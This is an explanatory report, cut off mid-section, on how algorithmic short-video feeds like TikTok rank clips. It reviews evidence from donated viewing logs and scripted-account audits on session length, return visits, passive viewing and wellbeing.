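# Algorithmic Short-Video Feeds: Evidence on Engagement, Passive Viewing, Return Visits and Wellbeing

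## How a short-video feed chooses clips and how its use is measured

A short-video feed shows brief clips one at a time, each filling the phone screen, and the viewer swipes to start the next. The feed has no end, and a program picks the clips for each viewer. The Chinese company ByteDance brought the format to a mass audience with Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere. Instagram and Facebook followed with Reels, and YouTube with Shorts. TikTok has more than a billion monthly users. Kuaishou, Douyin's rival in China, has hundreds of millions of daily users, and its engineers publish papers about their system that are among the better sources on how such feeds work.

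On the social networks of the 2000s, a person's friends and subscriptions determined which posts could appear. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes a gradual shift towards posts that friends pass along, and then towards posts that a program predicts the viewer will respond to. TikTok went far in that direction, with a default screen, the For You feed, that consists mostly of clips from accounts the viewer does not follow. Facebook now works partly the same way. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* (2025), several models together choose and order its videos, including reels from strangers.

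People worry that short-video feeds make visits longer, bring users back more often, lead them to watch rather than take part, and leave them feeling worse. Judging these worries requires some knowledge of how the feed chooses clips and what researchers count when they measure use.

### Between one swipe and the next

A short-video feed chooses clips with a recommender, a program that predicts how a viewer will respond to each available clip and ranks the clips by those predictions. The ranking is personalised when it depends on the viewer's own past behaviour.

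No company can score every clip for every viewer. On Kuaishou, creators upload tens of millions of short videos and live streams a day, according to *Pantheon* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers. The feed therefore chooses clips in stages. A fast, rough model picks a few hundred candidates from a pool of billions by comparing a numerical summary of the viewer with one of each clip. A slower model then estimates how likely the viewer is to click on each candidate, watch it for a long time, comment on it and so on. A final step combines those estimates into one score per clip, and the dozen or so highest-scoring clips go to the phone.

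TikTok describes the same basic process in *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system*, an undated page on its website. The steps are candidate selection, prediction, ranking, a similarity check and a set of rules. Only clips that have passed moderation can become candidates. The similarity check replaces top-ranked clips that are too similar, for instance because they share a sound. The rules are unrelated to predicted interest, and include showing some creators from the viewer's region and leaving out posts by account holders under 16. A clip with a high score is therefore likely to appear, but not guaranteed to.

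According to the same page, the system's inputs include the clips a person has recently watched, finished, liked or skipped, the accounts they follow, their region and language, and facts about the clip such as its length, soundtrack and hashtags. It uses these to predict whether the viewer will like, share, comment on, save, finish or skip the clip, watch it for a certain length of time, follow its author, tap the soundtrack or mark the clip "Not Interested".

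Once a clip plays, whatever the viewer does becomes new data, even swiping away after a second. On Douyin, recommendations can shift within minutes of such feedback, according to Pandaily's *Douyin's Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025). If someone spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with clips averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, the company will have recorded that person's responses to more than half a million videos, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

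A new user has no record of past activity. TikTok (2023), in a post first published in 2020, says it invites new users to choose categories such as pets or travel, and starts those who decline on a general selection of popular clips. It also mixes in clips outside a person's apparent interests, partly to find out what else they might watch.

Engineers distinguish explicit signals, such as a like or a follow, from implicit ones, such as how long a clip stays on the screen. TikTok says it treats finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest and living in the same country as the creator as a weak one. Outsiders have had to test how closely the feed follows each signal. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) did so in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, using accounts they controlled.

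### The score

In its simplest form, the number that decides a clip's place is a weighted sum of predicted responses:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{share}}P(\text{share}) + w_{\text{finish}}P(\text{finish}) + w_{\text{time}}E(\text{seconds watched})$$

Each P is a probability between 0 and 1. E is the expected watch time, averaged over everything the viewer might do. Each w is a weight that sets how much the corresponding response counts.

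The clips and numbers in this example are invented. Clip A shows a dog and lasts 12 seconds. The feed's model predicts that 70% of viewers similar to the user will finish it and the rest will leave after 2 seconds, so the expected watch time is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9 seconds. Clip B shows a bicycle repair and lasts 60 seconds. The model predicts that 30% will finish it and the rest will leave after 10 seconds, so the expected watch time is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25 seconds.

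| Predicted response | Weight | Clip A: prediction → points | Clip B: prediction → points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10 | 0.10 → 1.0 | 0.04 → 0.4 |
| Share | 20 | 0.02 → 0.4 | 0.01 → 0.2 |
| Finish | 1 | 0.70 → 0.7 | 0.30 → 0.3 |
| Seconds watched | 0.1 | 9 → 0.9 | 25 → 2.5 |
| **Score** | | **3.0** | **3.4** |

The dog clip is ahead on likes, shares and completion (watching a clip to its end), but the bicycle repair clip scores higher overall because the viewer is expected to watch it for 16 seconds longer. If the weight on each second of watching were halved to 0.05, the dog clip would win by 2.55 to 2.15, with the same viewer and clips.

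Much therefore depends on who sets the weights, which engineers did by hand for years. Cao and colleagues give a simplified example of the tuning procedure in which accuracy on long views counts for 5 and accuracy on clicks for 2, and they say such numbers reflect experts' judgment of business importance. Their example formula also multiplies some terms together, so a weighted sum only approximates what companies run.

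Kuaishou has since begun to replace the formulas with neural networks that learn to merge the predictions, partly because people show approval in different ways. In *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that new users follow accounts at more than twice the rate of the most active ones, and that viewers tend to respond to film and television clips by watching longer and to music clips by liking, following and saving. Using one set of weights for everybody does not account for these differences. Their network learns from comparisons in which a clip that drew several positive responses ranks above a clip that drew one, which ranks above a clip that drew none.

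TikTok's actual weights remain secret. The nearest the public has come is an internal document that Ben Smith of the *New York Times* obtained in 2021. Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, reported four goals for the algorithm: value to the user, long-term value to the user, value to creators and value to the platform. The formula in the document, as Gizmodo reproduced it, was

$$P_{\text{like}} V_{\text{like}} + P_{\text{comment}} V_{\text{comment}} + E_{\text{playtime}} V_{\text{playtime}} + P_{\text{play}} V_{\text{play}}$$

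TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine, and the document described the equation as highly simplified. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the document also suggested adjusting the score. Clips by a creator the viewer had watched before might move up, while clips in a category the viewer had already seen that day might move down to avoid boring the viewer.

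*ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push* (TechNode, 2025) reported that Douyin went further in March 2025 and published the principles of its algorithm on a new website. According to Pandaily, the core is again the predicted probability of an action multiplied by a value weight for that action. Douyin also explained that it optimised mainly for completion in its early days, when most clips ran 15 seconds. That stopped working once longer videos arrived because, as the table above shows, a high weight on completion favours short clips.

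Findings about the American TikTok feed from earlier years may not describe the one people have now. ByteDance moved the American TikTok into a joint venture with non-Chinese investors in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the venture would retrain the recommender. According to the venture's announcement, on the website of the investment firm Silver Lake, the retraining will use American user data.

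### Autoplay, endless scroll and the missing last page

Autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications are part of the app's design and work with any method of ranking clips. If the app picked clips at random, the next clip would still start by itself, each swipe would still bring another, and the app could still send notifications to bring viewers back.

Autoplay starts the next clip without a decision from the viewer, who has to choose to stop. Endless scroll removes the point at which a person would ordinarily pause and consider whether to continue, such as the last page of a newspaper or the credits of a television episode. A feed of 20-second clips has hundreds of endings a day, but another clip immediately follows each one.

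In February 2026 the European Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender as features of TikTok that may encourage compulsive use (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the preliminary findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In its announcement, the Commission cited scientific research on compulsive behaviour but did not estimate how much each feature contributes, which one would need to know to choose between the remedies.

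Experiments that change different parts of a feed can get different results without contradicting each other. Replacing personalised clips with random ones tests only personalisation, because autoplay and endless scroll keep running. Adding a pause screen interrupts the scroll but doesn't change how clips are ranked, so it could shorten visits even if random clips do not, or the reverse.

### What researchers count

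Much of what outsiders know about real use comes from data donation, in which users request their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) is based on records donated by 347 TikTok users. The viewing history in these records lists each clip and when it started, but not when a visit began or ended, so researchers have to decide that themselves.

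A session is a stretch of viewing without a long break, but the cut-off for "long" varies between studies. If a person watches from 8:00 to 8:10, from 8:14 to 8:20 and from 13:00 to 13:05, a three-minute cut-off gives three sessions averaging 7 minutes. A five-minute cut-off merges the two morning stretches, giving two sessions averaging 12.5 minutes. The cut-off also affects return frequency, the number of separate sessions in a day or week, and the session gap, the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. With the five-minute cut-off, the four-minute morning break no longer counts as a session gap. Studies with different cut-offs could therefore report longer visits or more visits for the same behaviour.

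Some papers, including one by Zannettou and colleagues, call completion "attention". But a 12-second clip is far easier to finish than a 60-second one, so a rise in completion may only mean that the clips got shorter.

Active interaction means liking, saving, sharing, commenting or posting, and passive viewing means watching clips without doing any of these. He and colleagues repeatedly saw new models at Kuaishou predict both watch time and interactions better on stored data, but then increase watch time and reduce interactions with real users. They also point out that watch time distorts the count of interactions, and propose measuring the probability of an interaction per unit of time. Suppose a person liked 5 clips in 10 minutes last month and likes 6 clips in 20 minutes now. That person has become more active by total likes but more passive by likes per minute.

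Wellbeing covers life satisfaction, mood, and symptoms of conditions such as depression and anxiety. Researchers assess it almost entirely with questionnaires, which differ in what they measure. A person's mood score can fall during a bad week while their life satisfaction score stays the same, so a result for "wellbeing" is hard to interpret without knowing which questionnaire was used.

Problematic use is use that a person reports as hard to control or harmful. It is not a recognised diagnosis. On the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, a common measure, people rate how often in the past year they have thought a great deal about social media (salience), felt an urge to use it more and more (tolerance), used it to forget personal problems (mood modification), tried and failed to cut down (relapse), become restless or troubled when unable to use it (withdrawal), and used it so much that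 their work or studies suffered (conflict). Each answer scores from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"), so totals range from 6 to 30.

The question about forgetting personal problems would create some link between high scores and low mood even if the app had no effect on mood, because people with more problems have more to forget.

### Which came first

In November 2026 the European Commission wrote in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This mechanism makes the field hard to study.

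A hypothetical student who is sleeping badly and feeling low watches a clip about loneliness to the end. The recommender raises its estimate of how long the student will watch similar clips and shows more of them. Some hold the student's attention, and the estimate rises again. A month later, a researcher finds heavy use, a feed full of sad clips and a poor score on a depression questionnaire. The researcher can't tell from these data whether the low mood led the student to linger on sad clips, the clips deepened the low mood, or the hours of viewing did harm by reducing sleep, regardless of what the clips showed.

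In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), Brown University economist Aarushi Kalra describes the difficulty as endogeneity, meaning that behaviour and recommendations depend on each other because the algorithm learns from past use. Kalra also asks how much people's behaviour changes with what they see. If tastes are fixed, users will look for the same material under almost any feed, but if exposure alters tastes, a different feed would in time change what they look for.

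A link between short-video feeds and how people behave or feel can therefore have three explanations:

1. **The feed changes the user.** Curation, the feed's own contribution to what someone sees, lengthens the visits or lowers the mood of a person who would otherwise have watched less or felt better.
2. **The user shapes the feed.** Predisposition, the tastes, habits, mood or illness a person already has, determines what they watch and for how long, and the feed mirrors it.
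3. **A third factor drives both.** Unemployment, a break-up or a run of sleepless nights gives a person more hours to fill and also makes them unhappy.

A survey taken at a single moment can't show whether viewing causes depression, depression causes viewing, or something else causes both. Following the same people over months helps to establish which change came first, but a break-up in January can still raise viewing in February and depression in March without the viewing causing the depression. Assigning feeds at random gives much stronger evidence because it spreads predispositions and outside troubles roughly evenly across the groups. Any later difference beyond what chance would produce must then come from what the experimenter changed.

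The explanations can still be true together. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns against blaming either the algorithm or human nature for effects that come from their interaction. The student's low mood came first, but the feed may have made it worse, while a cheerful classmate with the same app got cooking videos. An experiment that averaged the two could show almost no effect.

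## What logged viewing histories show about sessions and return visits

Data donation depends on the legal right people in many countries have to a copy of the records a platform keeps on them. In the European Union, this right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation. A TikTok user requests the file in the app's settings, waits a few days for it, and uploads it to the researchers' website, which typically deletes private messages and other identifying details before accepting the rest. The right has become more valuable to researchers as platforms have closed, or begun charging for, the data services academics used to rely on, according to Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*.

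With donated viewing histories, researchers don't have to rely on people's estimates of their own use, which are often poor. They can also ask the same volunteers to fill in a questionnaire and match the answers to the logs.

Platforms differ in how much viewing history they include in the data files they give users. YouTube's file goes back to the day the user opened the account. Instagram's lists likes and messages but not what a person watched. *What the Tech Giants don't want you to know* (2025), a study by Analysis & Numbers for Denmark's digital ministry, collected Instagram files from 104 people and could not reconstruct any of their feeds. Research with donated logs therefore deals mostly with TikTok and cannot examine viewing on Reels. People who donated TikTok files to Zannettou and colleagues in early 2022 received their whole viewing history, while later donors in other projects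 received the last 180 days or about a year.

### From timestamps to sessions

TikTok's file gives only the time each clip started, so researchers work out how long a person watched it using the start time of the next clip.

In an invented log, clips start at 21:00:00, 21:00:12, 21:00:40, 21:01:05 and 21:20:00. The gaps between them are 12 seconds, 28 seconds, 25 seconds and almost 19 minutes. The first three are plausible viewing times. The last is surely a break, so the session ended with the fourth clip. It would be harder to tell whether a gap of two or three minutes was a break.

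Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, let the data choose the cut-off, with a method that Halfaker and colleagues had proposed in 2015. On a logarithmic scale, the intervals between neighbouring timestamps form two overlapping humps. The larger one consists mostly of clips that people watched, and the smaller one of time away from the app. Yang and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each:

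$$p(x) = \pi\, N(x;\mu_1,\sigma_1) + (1-\pi)\, N(x;\mu_2,\sigma_2)$$

Here x is the logarithm of the interval, π is the share of intervals that belong to viewing, and each N is a bell curve with its own centre μ and width σ. The curves cross at 181 seconds, and an interval longer than this is more likely to be a break than viewing. About 96% of the intervals were shorter.

With the same method, Zannettou and colleagues got a cut-off of 105 seconds on their older data. Analysis & Numbers used two minutes. In *Self-Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026) chose five minutes for their 103 participants, most of them young women recruited in Australia, and got similar results with ten and fifteen. A three-and-a-half-minute pause to answer a message would end a session in three of these four studies.

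Any cut-off can both overcount and undercount viewing time. A person who leaves a clip looping while answering the door is counted as watching it. The last clip of every session is left out of the total, because the next timestamp may come hours later. Among the heaviest users in Yang and colleagues' data, a clip stayed on screen for about 17 seconds, so the total for someone with ten sessions a day would miss roughly three minutes of viewing. Because of these missing clips, Zannettou and colleagues treat their daily totals as lower bounds.

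All of this assumes that TikTok's log is complete. Three members of Yang and colleagues' team checked by filming their own screens for about ten minutes of use and then requesting their files, which matched the recordings exactly. This supports the accuracy of the view records, though ten minutes is a small test. But Zannettou and colleagues found two months in which none of their donors had any recorded likes, presumably because TikTok's logging had failed.

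### More visits of the same length

Yang and colleagues studied whether problematic use can be recognised from people's logs. They surveyed 1,590 TikTok users through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, using the six Bergen questions reworded for TikTok. They labelled people "highly likely addicted" if they answered "sometimes" or more often to at least four of the six questions, or if they agreed with the statement "I consider myself addicted to TikTok". This group had 436 people, or 27% of the sample. Of the rest, those with two or three such answers formed a moderate group, and the others formed a low one.

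"Sometimes" is a low threshold for addiction. In the high group, 97% said they had at least sometimes used TikTok to forget personal problems, but only 41% said it had at least sometimes harmed their work or studies, and 33% said they had at least sometimes felt restless without it. Yang and colleagues define addiction by the harm it does. By that definition, much of the group would be hard to call addicted, so "high scorers" is a safer name for them.

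All 1,590 people were invited to donate their TikTok files in return for $5 to $16. Of the 430 who signed up, 187 returned. Of those, 48 were dropped because their history covered fewer than 90 days, and 32 because they had requested the file in the wrong format. The remaining 107 donated records of 4.2 million video views.

| Average per donor | High scorers (39) | Moderate (33) | Low (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
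| Viewing per day | 87 min | 62 min | 50 min |
| Session length | 8.6 min | 7.9 min | 8.1 min |
| Session gap | about 4 h | about 5 h | about 9 h |
| Clips watched to the end | 29% | 31% | 29% |
| Clips liked, shared or saved | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Viewing between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. | 44% | 50% | 51% |

High scorers watched 37 minutes a day more than low scorers because they opened the app more often. Their sessions were about as long as those of low scorers. They also did more of their watching in the evening and at night. Yang and colleagues expected high scorers to watch more passively, but found no reliable difference in completion or interaction. With groups of 39 and 35 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

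They also checked whether the result was circular. The Bergen question about harm to work or studies mentions using TikTok "so much", which could have put heavy users in the high group by definition. When they reset everyone's answer to that question to "very rarely", four people left the high group and the pattern stayed the same. Similar resets for the questions on thinking about TikTok and on failing to cut down didn't change the pattern either.

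Age and sex are a more serious concern. Of the 39 high scorers, 17 were under 25, compared with 7 of the 35 low scorers, and 24 were women, compared with 12. Yang and colleagues did not adjust for either, so part of the difference in return visits may be due to, for example, students having free time between lectures.

The logs were poor at identifying individual high scorers. Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network on four features: daily viewing time, clips per session, session gap and the share of clips with cheerful descriptions. It flagged about 27 of the 107 donors as high scorers and was right about 18 of them, so it missed more than half of the 39 actual high scorers. Adding people's own answers about how often they used TikTok raised the number found to about 25. The groups were hard to separate because their viewing times overlapped. At least 11 high scorers watched for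 less time than the average low scorer, and at least 6 low scorers watched for longer than the average high scorer. A regulator using screen time to find people in trouble would miss many of them and flag many people who are fine.

### How many visits a day?

The figures in the table give two ways of working out how often people opened TikTok, and the answers disagree.

Dividing daily minutes by session length gives about 10 sessions a day for the high scorers (87 ÷ 8.6) and about 6 for the low scorers (50 ÷ 8.1).

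The session gap gives a different count. One full cycle is a gap plus a session, so the number of cycles in a day is

$$\text{sessions per day} = \frac{24}{\text{average gap} + \text{average session length}}$$

with everything in hours. For high scorers that is 24 ÷ (4.0 + 0.14), or 5.8. For low scorers, whose average gap in one of Yang and colleagues' reruns was 8.9 hours, it is 24 ÷ (8.9 + 0.14), or 2.7. Each figure is around half of the one from the first method.

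Dividing 24 hours by the average gap between visits gives too few visits per day when the gaps are averaged across people, because those who seldom open the app have long gaps that dominate the average. Suppose one person opens TikTok twelve times a day and another twice. Ignoring the minutes spent watching, their gaps are 2 hours and 12 hours, which average 7 hours, and 24 ÷ 7 is 3.4 visits a day. The true average is seven. Sleep doesn't cause the error, since the formula gives the right count for a single daily user even with the night included as one long gap.

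Days without viewing may widen the difference. If a person opens TikTok ten times on Saturday and not at all on Sunday, the long break counts as a gap. But adding up a log day by day usually gives an average over only the days with some viewing, which leaves Sunday out.

Neither count is exact, since dividing one average by another can also mislead. But session length probably varied less between people than gaps did, so 10 and 6 are likely closer to what happened on a day when the donors used the app. Yang and colleagues used the gaps to conclude that high scorers return twice as often as low scorers. The ratio calculated from minutes is about 1.6. By either method, high scorers return more often, and the extra visits account for nearly all of their extra viewing.

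### Checkers and stayers

A group average of eight or nine minutes per session can include people with quite different habits. The 97 people who gave Analysis & Numbers their TikTok files averaged 90 minutes a day, and the analysts sorted them into three types by behaviour. One type opened the app 22 times a day, for about 6 minutes and 25 clips each time. Another opened it 14 times a day, for about 8 minutes and 48 clips. The lightest users had 8 sessions a day of 4 minutes each.

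These figures multiply out to fairly similar daily totals on TikTok, 132 minutes for the constant checkers and 112 for the stayers, although the checkers interrupted their day 1.5 times as often. The types did not differ in age or sex.

The Danish study's average of 20 sessions a day for all donors looks wrong. No type of donor accounts for more than 41% of the total, and with those shares the average could not exceed about 16. The study may have used different kinds of average for the whole group and for the types. The figure of 20 should be treated with caution.

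Some donors do not fit any of the types. The study describes Laura, aged 15, who on a typical day spends three hours on TikTok and watches 1,012 clips in only seven sessions, averaging about 26 minutes each. She used the app every day for a year.

A student project in Milan, *Temporal Content Consumption on TikTok* by Salchner, Theodoulides and colleagues, found the same split among six people. Some opened the app often and briefly, while others used it for long stretches, usually at predictable times such as late evening. Short and long sessions contained much the same kinds of clips, which the team took as a sign that personal routine affects session length more than content does. Six people are too few to establish this, but the idea is worth testing. The data also included only likes and saved clips, so half an hour of scrolling without either would not appear, and a session that ran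 past midnight was counted as two.

Long sessions are rare but may account for a large share of viewing. Griffiths and colleagues counted a monthly average of 171 sessions and 6,070 clips per participant, with fewer than 8 sessions lasting more than an hour. At 15 seconds a clip, 6,070 clips take about 25 hours, so the long sessions would make up roughly a third of all viewing. Half of the participants had three or fewer long sessions in the month, while one had 46. Average session length is therefore a poor guide to how often people lose an evening to the feed.

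### Does use grow over time?

The older evidence comes from Zannettou and colleagues, who analyzed 9.2 million views from 347 data donors between July 2020 and February 2022. They numbered each person's days from the first day of viewing and counted only days on which that person watched something. Average viewing time rose from 29 minutes on day 1 to more than 50 minutes by day 120, and the number of clips watched roughly doubled, from 107 a day to more than 200.

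Zannettou and colleagues found the same rise in average daily viewing time when they repeated the analysis with only the 26% of donors who had 120 active days, so the rise was not caused by light users dropping out of the sample. Dropout can raise an average even if nobody watches more. For example, if ten people watch for 10 minutes a day and ten watch for 50, the average is 30 minutes, but it becomes 50 if the light users stop.

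However, leaving out idle days means that a person who goes from 20 minutes every day to an hour every fourth day appears to have tripled their use, even though their weekly total has fallen. The finding is about how much people watch on the days when they open the app.

Donors finished about 45% of clips throughout, although Zannettou and colleagues had expected the share to rise as the recommender gathered months of data on each person. They suggest that completion may be hard to predict, or that TikTok may deliberately mix in clips people will skip because unpredictable rewards keep people watching. Viewers may also become pickier as they see more clips. The share of strangers' clips that people liked did rise, from 6% at the start to 12% after 120 days.

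In 2025 the Washington Post ran a larger analysis, using six months of watch history from more than 1,100 volunteers, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). The newspaper followed the daily use of about 800 of the American volunteers over five months. Gallagher's *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (2025) reports that light users went from 32 minutes a day to 45 after one week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months, while heavy users stayed at around 4 hours.

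Light users also went from opening the app 4 times a day to 8. Their average visit grew only from 8 minutes to about 9, so nearly all of the growth in their viewing time came from extra visits, as with Yang and colleagues' high scorers. Heavy users opened the app about 20 times a day, for 12 minutes each time. Everyone swiped faster by the end, with light users swiping every 12.9 seconds instead of every 15.1.

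Some of the light users' rise is probably an artefact of the sorting. The Post ranked people by how active they were at the start (Pasricha, 2025, *Analyzing TikTok Usage*). Someone who normally watches for an hour a day but was on a camping trip when the record began would count as a light user, and their viewing would rise when they got home. This effect, called regression to the mean, should appear quickly and then stop. A third of the rise, 13 of 39 minutes, did come in the first week, but light users' viewing kept rising for months afterwards. Heavy users' viewing should also have fallen, since some of them would have started with an unusually busy week, but it held steady. So there was probably a real increase, though smaller than 39 minutes.

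The Danish logs contain a longer series for YouTube. Analysis & Numbers found that time on YouTube rose from 36 to 70 minutes a day after Shorts arrived in 2021, and presents this as evidence that the short format holds people longer. The figures come from 71 donors, in a study where the median age at donation was 20. Someone who was 20 in 2025 was 16 when Shorts launched, so some of the rise could come from growing older, for example because parents have less say over their phone use.

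### Three explanations for rising use

If the rise is real, the feed could be causing it by fitting the viewer better with each week of data. Habit could cause it too, if people come to open TikTok whenever they wait in line, regardless of what the feed offers. People who tire of the app may also drop out of the data.

The logs give conflicting evidence about whether the feed came to suit viewers better. Zannettou and colleagues found that likes grew over time, which suggests that it did. Flat completion and faster swiping suggest that it didn't, unless viewers with plenty of good clips waiting become quicker to abandon a mediocre one. The growth was in visits rather than in minutes per visit, which could be a sign of habit. But people would also return more often to a feed they had learned to expect good clips from, so return visits can't distinguish habit from a better fit. Every donor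 got the personalised feed, and nobody knows what the same person would have done with another one.

Zannettou and colleagues' check dealt with donors whose records were short, but it could not account for people who had given up TikTok before the study began, because the team accepted only records spanning at least three months from people who still used the app. Yang and colleagues required 90 days of viewing. Somebody who had tried TikTok in the spring and deleted it by the summer also had little reason to volunteer for the Post's analysis. A sample of people who stayed will show more growth than a sample of everyone who tried the app.

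Logs also don't record the setting in which people watch. Yang and colleagues suspect this is why their classifier did badly, and they compare viewing with drinking, which is less worrying among friends than alone. A dancer who swaps clips with her troupe and a man who scrolls to avoid seeing anyone may have identical logs.

Donated viewing histories come from a self-selected group. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Keusch and colleagues in which about 80% of more than 900 German Facebook users said they were willing to donate, but only about a third of those did. Wedel and colleagues found in 2026 that TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. Yang and colleagues obtained data from 7% of the people they surveyed. Payment can also attract people outside the target population. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their Facebook advertisements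 at Americans, but 52% of their participants lived in Africa, and they rejected 31 files from people trying to get paid twice for the same data.

Rates of liking show how much this matters. Zannettou and colleagues' donors left about 12 likes per 100 views. In Yang and colleagues' sample, likes, shares and saves together came to 8 or 9 per 100 views. The Danish donors left 2 to 3 likes per 100 views, and even that is too high, because their files included likes from years for which TikTok no longer supplied the views. Each sample alone would give a quite different idea of how passive TikTok users are.

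## Which signals the feed follows

A donated viewing history could be full of football because of the recommender or because the viewer is a fan who finishes every football clip. Researchers rule out the viewer's tastes by using test accounts, which are new accounts run by a script that watches, skips or likes clips by fixed rules. Because the rules don't change, any drift in the feed comes from the recommender's response to the scripted behaviour, apart from chance and changes in what is popular that week.

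To allow for chance and passing trends, researchers usually run accounts in pairs. Two new accounts with the same settings scroll at the same time, but only one likes a certain kind of clip, such as cooking videos, and the researchers compare the two feeds. They also need pairs that behave identically, because TikTok doesn't give even these accounts the same feed. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) found that 66% to 70% of the clips differed between two accounts that behaved identically. A difference between feeds is evidence that a like had an effect only if it grows faster than the difference between identically behaving accounts.

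Test accounts can show how the feed responds to behaviour, but not how it affects people. For example, a script programmed to stop after 250 clips will do so however good the clips are.

### Following, liking and watching

Boeker and Urman ran their accounts on TikTok's website in the summer of 2021, with about 20 sessions per test and 90 or 150 clips per session. For each session they calculated the share of clips that differed between the two feeds, then fitted a line to estimate how fast that share grew. The table gives the growth in percentage points per session.

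| What one account did differently | All tests | 90-clip tests only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Liked some clips | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Watched some clips for longer | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Followed a creator every other session | 1.59 | 2.03 |

Following had the largest effect, although the account followed only one randomly chosen creator every other session. The order of liking and watching depends on which tests are included. Liking ranks second in the paper's abstract, but watching ranks second in its results section, so treating them as tied is safest.

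Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated this kind of test in January and February 2025. It took them about nine person-months. Parts of the earlier code were missing, TikTok's website changed several times while they worked, and some of the 2021 scripts searched for clips about a football tournament that had ended long before. TikTok banned five of their accounts towards the end and 15 more afterwards. In Italy the bans came so quickly that the team abandoned testing there.

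They got a different ranking, with watching first and following second. Liking mattered only when the account liked clips on set topics. But the likes and follows may never have reached the recommender. When the team requested the accounts' data files from TikTok, the viewing histories matched the scripts almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while actions in the phone app appeared normally. The new ranking may therefore reflect a fault in the website rather than a change in the recommender.

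The results on watch time don't have this problem. Watching half of each clip that matched an interest and a quarter of each other clip made little difference to the feed. Watching matching clips twice had only slightly more effect than watching them once, but watching them four times had a strong effect. These tests leave out the choice viewers make most often, which is whether to finish a clip on a favourite subject or swipe it away within a second or two.

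The results also depended on how the team measured similarity. On its strict scale, two clips that share 2 of 10 hashtags are 20% similar, while on its lenient scale a single shared hashtag makes them 100% similar. Feeds in different countries were about a tenth as similar as two American feeds on the strict scale. On the lenient scale, feeds in different countries were about 65% similar, compared with 80–90% for two American feeds.

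Mosnar and colleagues also conclude that feeds have become much more varied, because the feeds of identical accounts were only 10% similar, compared with 35% in 2021. But the 2021 figure counts clips that appeared in both feeds, while the 10% figure compares hashtags, so they don't measure the same thing.

### How far a feed narrows

The interests in these tests were broad. One list of hashtags included Marvel films, Minecraft, puppies, jokes and couples, topics that an ordinary feed of popular videos would often match. Newer studies use a language model to judge whether each clip fits a narrower interest.

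For *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues ran 42 scripted accounts in the summer of 2024, each set up to show an interest in gaming, food or both. The script liked each matching clip, replayed it up to three times and followed its creator. It skipped other clips after 5% to 10% of their length. Gaming clips began to appear more often after an average of 66 clips, and food clips after 140. Over about a week, 67% of the clips shown to gaming accounts were about gaming, and 52% of those shown to food accounts were about food.

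TikTok removed the accounts with no assigned interests, which would have served as a baseline. The food and gaming groups can serve as baselines for each other instead, since food made up less than 4% of the clips shown to the first gaming accounts the team ran.

Baumann and colleagues also examined whether matching clips came in runs. Let *a* be the chance that a matching clip follows a non-matching one, and *b* the chance that it follows another matching one. The long-run share of matching clips is then

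$$s = \frac{a}{1 - b + a}$$

For gaming, *a* was 0.670 and *b* was 0.684, which gives a share of 68%. For food, they were 0.497 and 0.560, which gives 53%. Because *a* and *b* are close, the clip a viewer has just seen barely helps to predict the next one. The feed settled into a mix in which a third to a half of the clips were outside the interest, even though the account rewarded every match.

Results like these may not carry over to other subjects or later years. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. The feed adapted much more strongly to an interest in cooking than to one in vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory. US politics was the exception among the divisive topics, and there the feed drifted towards left-leaning clips, whereas some studies of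 the 2024 election had found a push to the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that US events may explain the drift. If so, a change in the supply of clips could alter a feed even if the recommender stayed the same.

### Telling the feed to stop

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether users can get rid of a topic once the feed has picked it up. They ran the test in the phone app with cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics.

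Each account first searched for its topic (cooking, betting or fitness) and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 clips in the For You feed, finishing those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. The cooking account got 89 cooking clips, the betting account 89 betting clips and the fitness account 76 fitness clips. Accounts that skipped everything got 17 cooking clips, 3 betting clips and 3 fitness clips.

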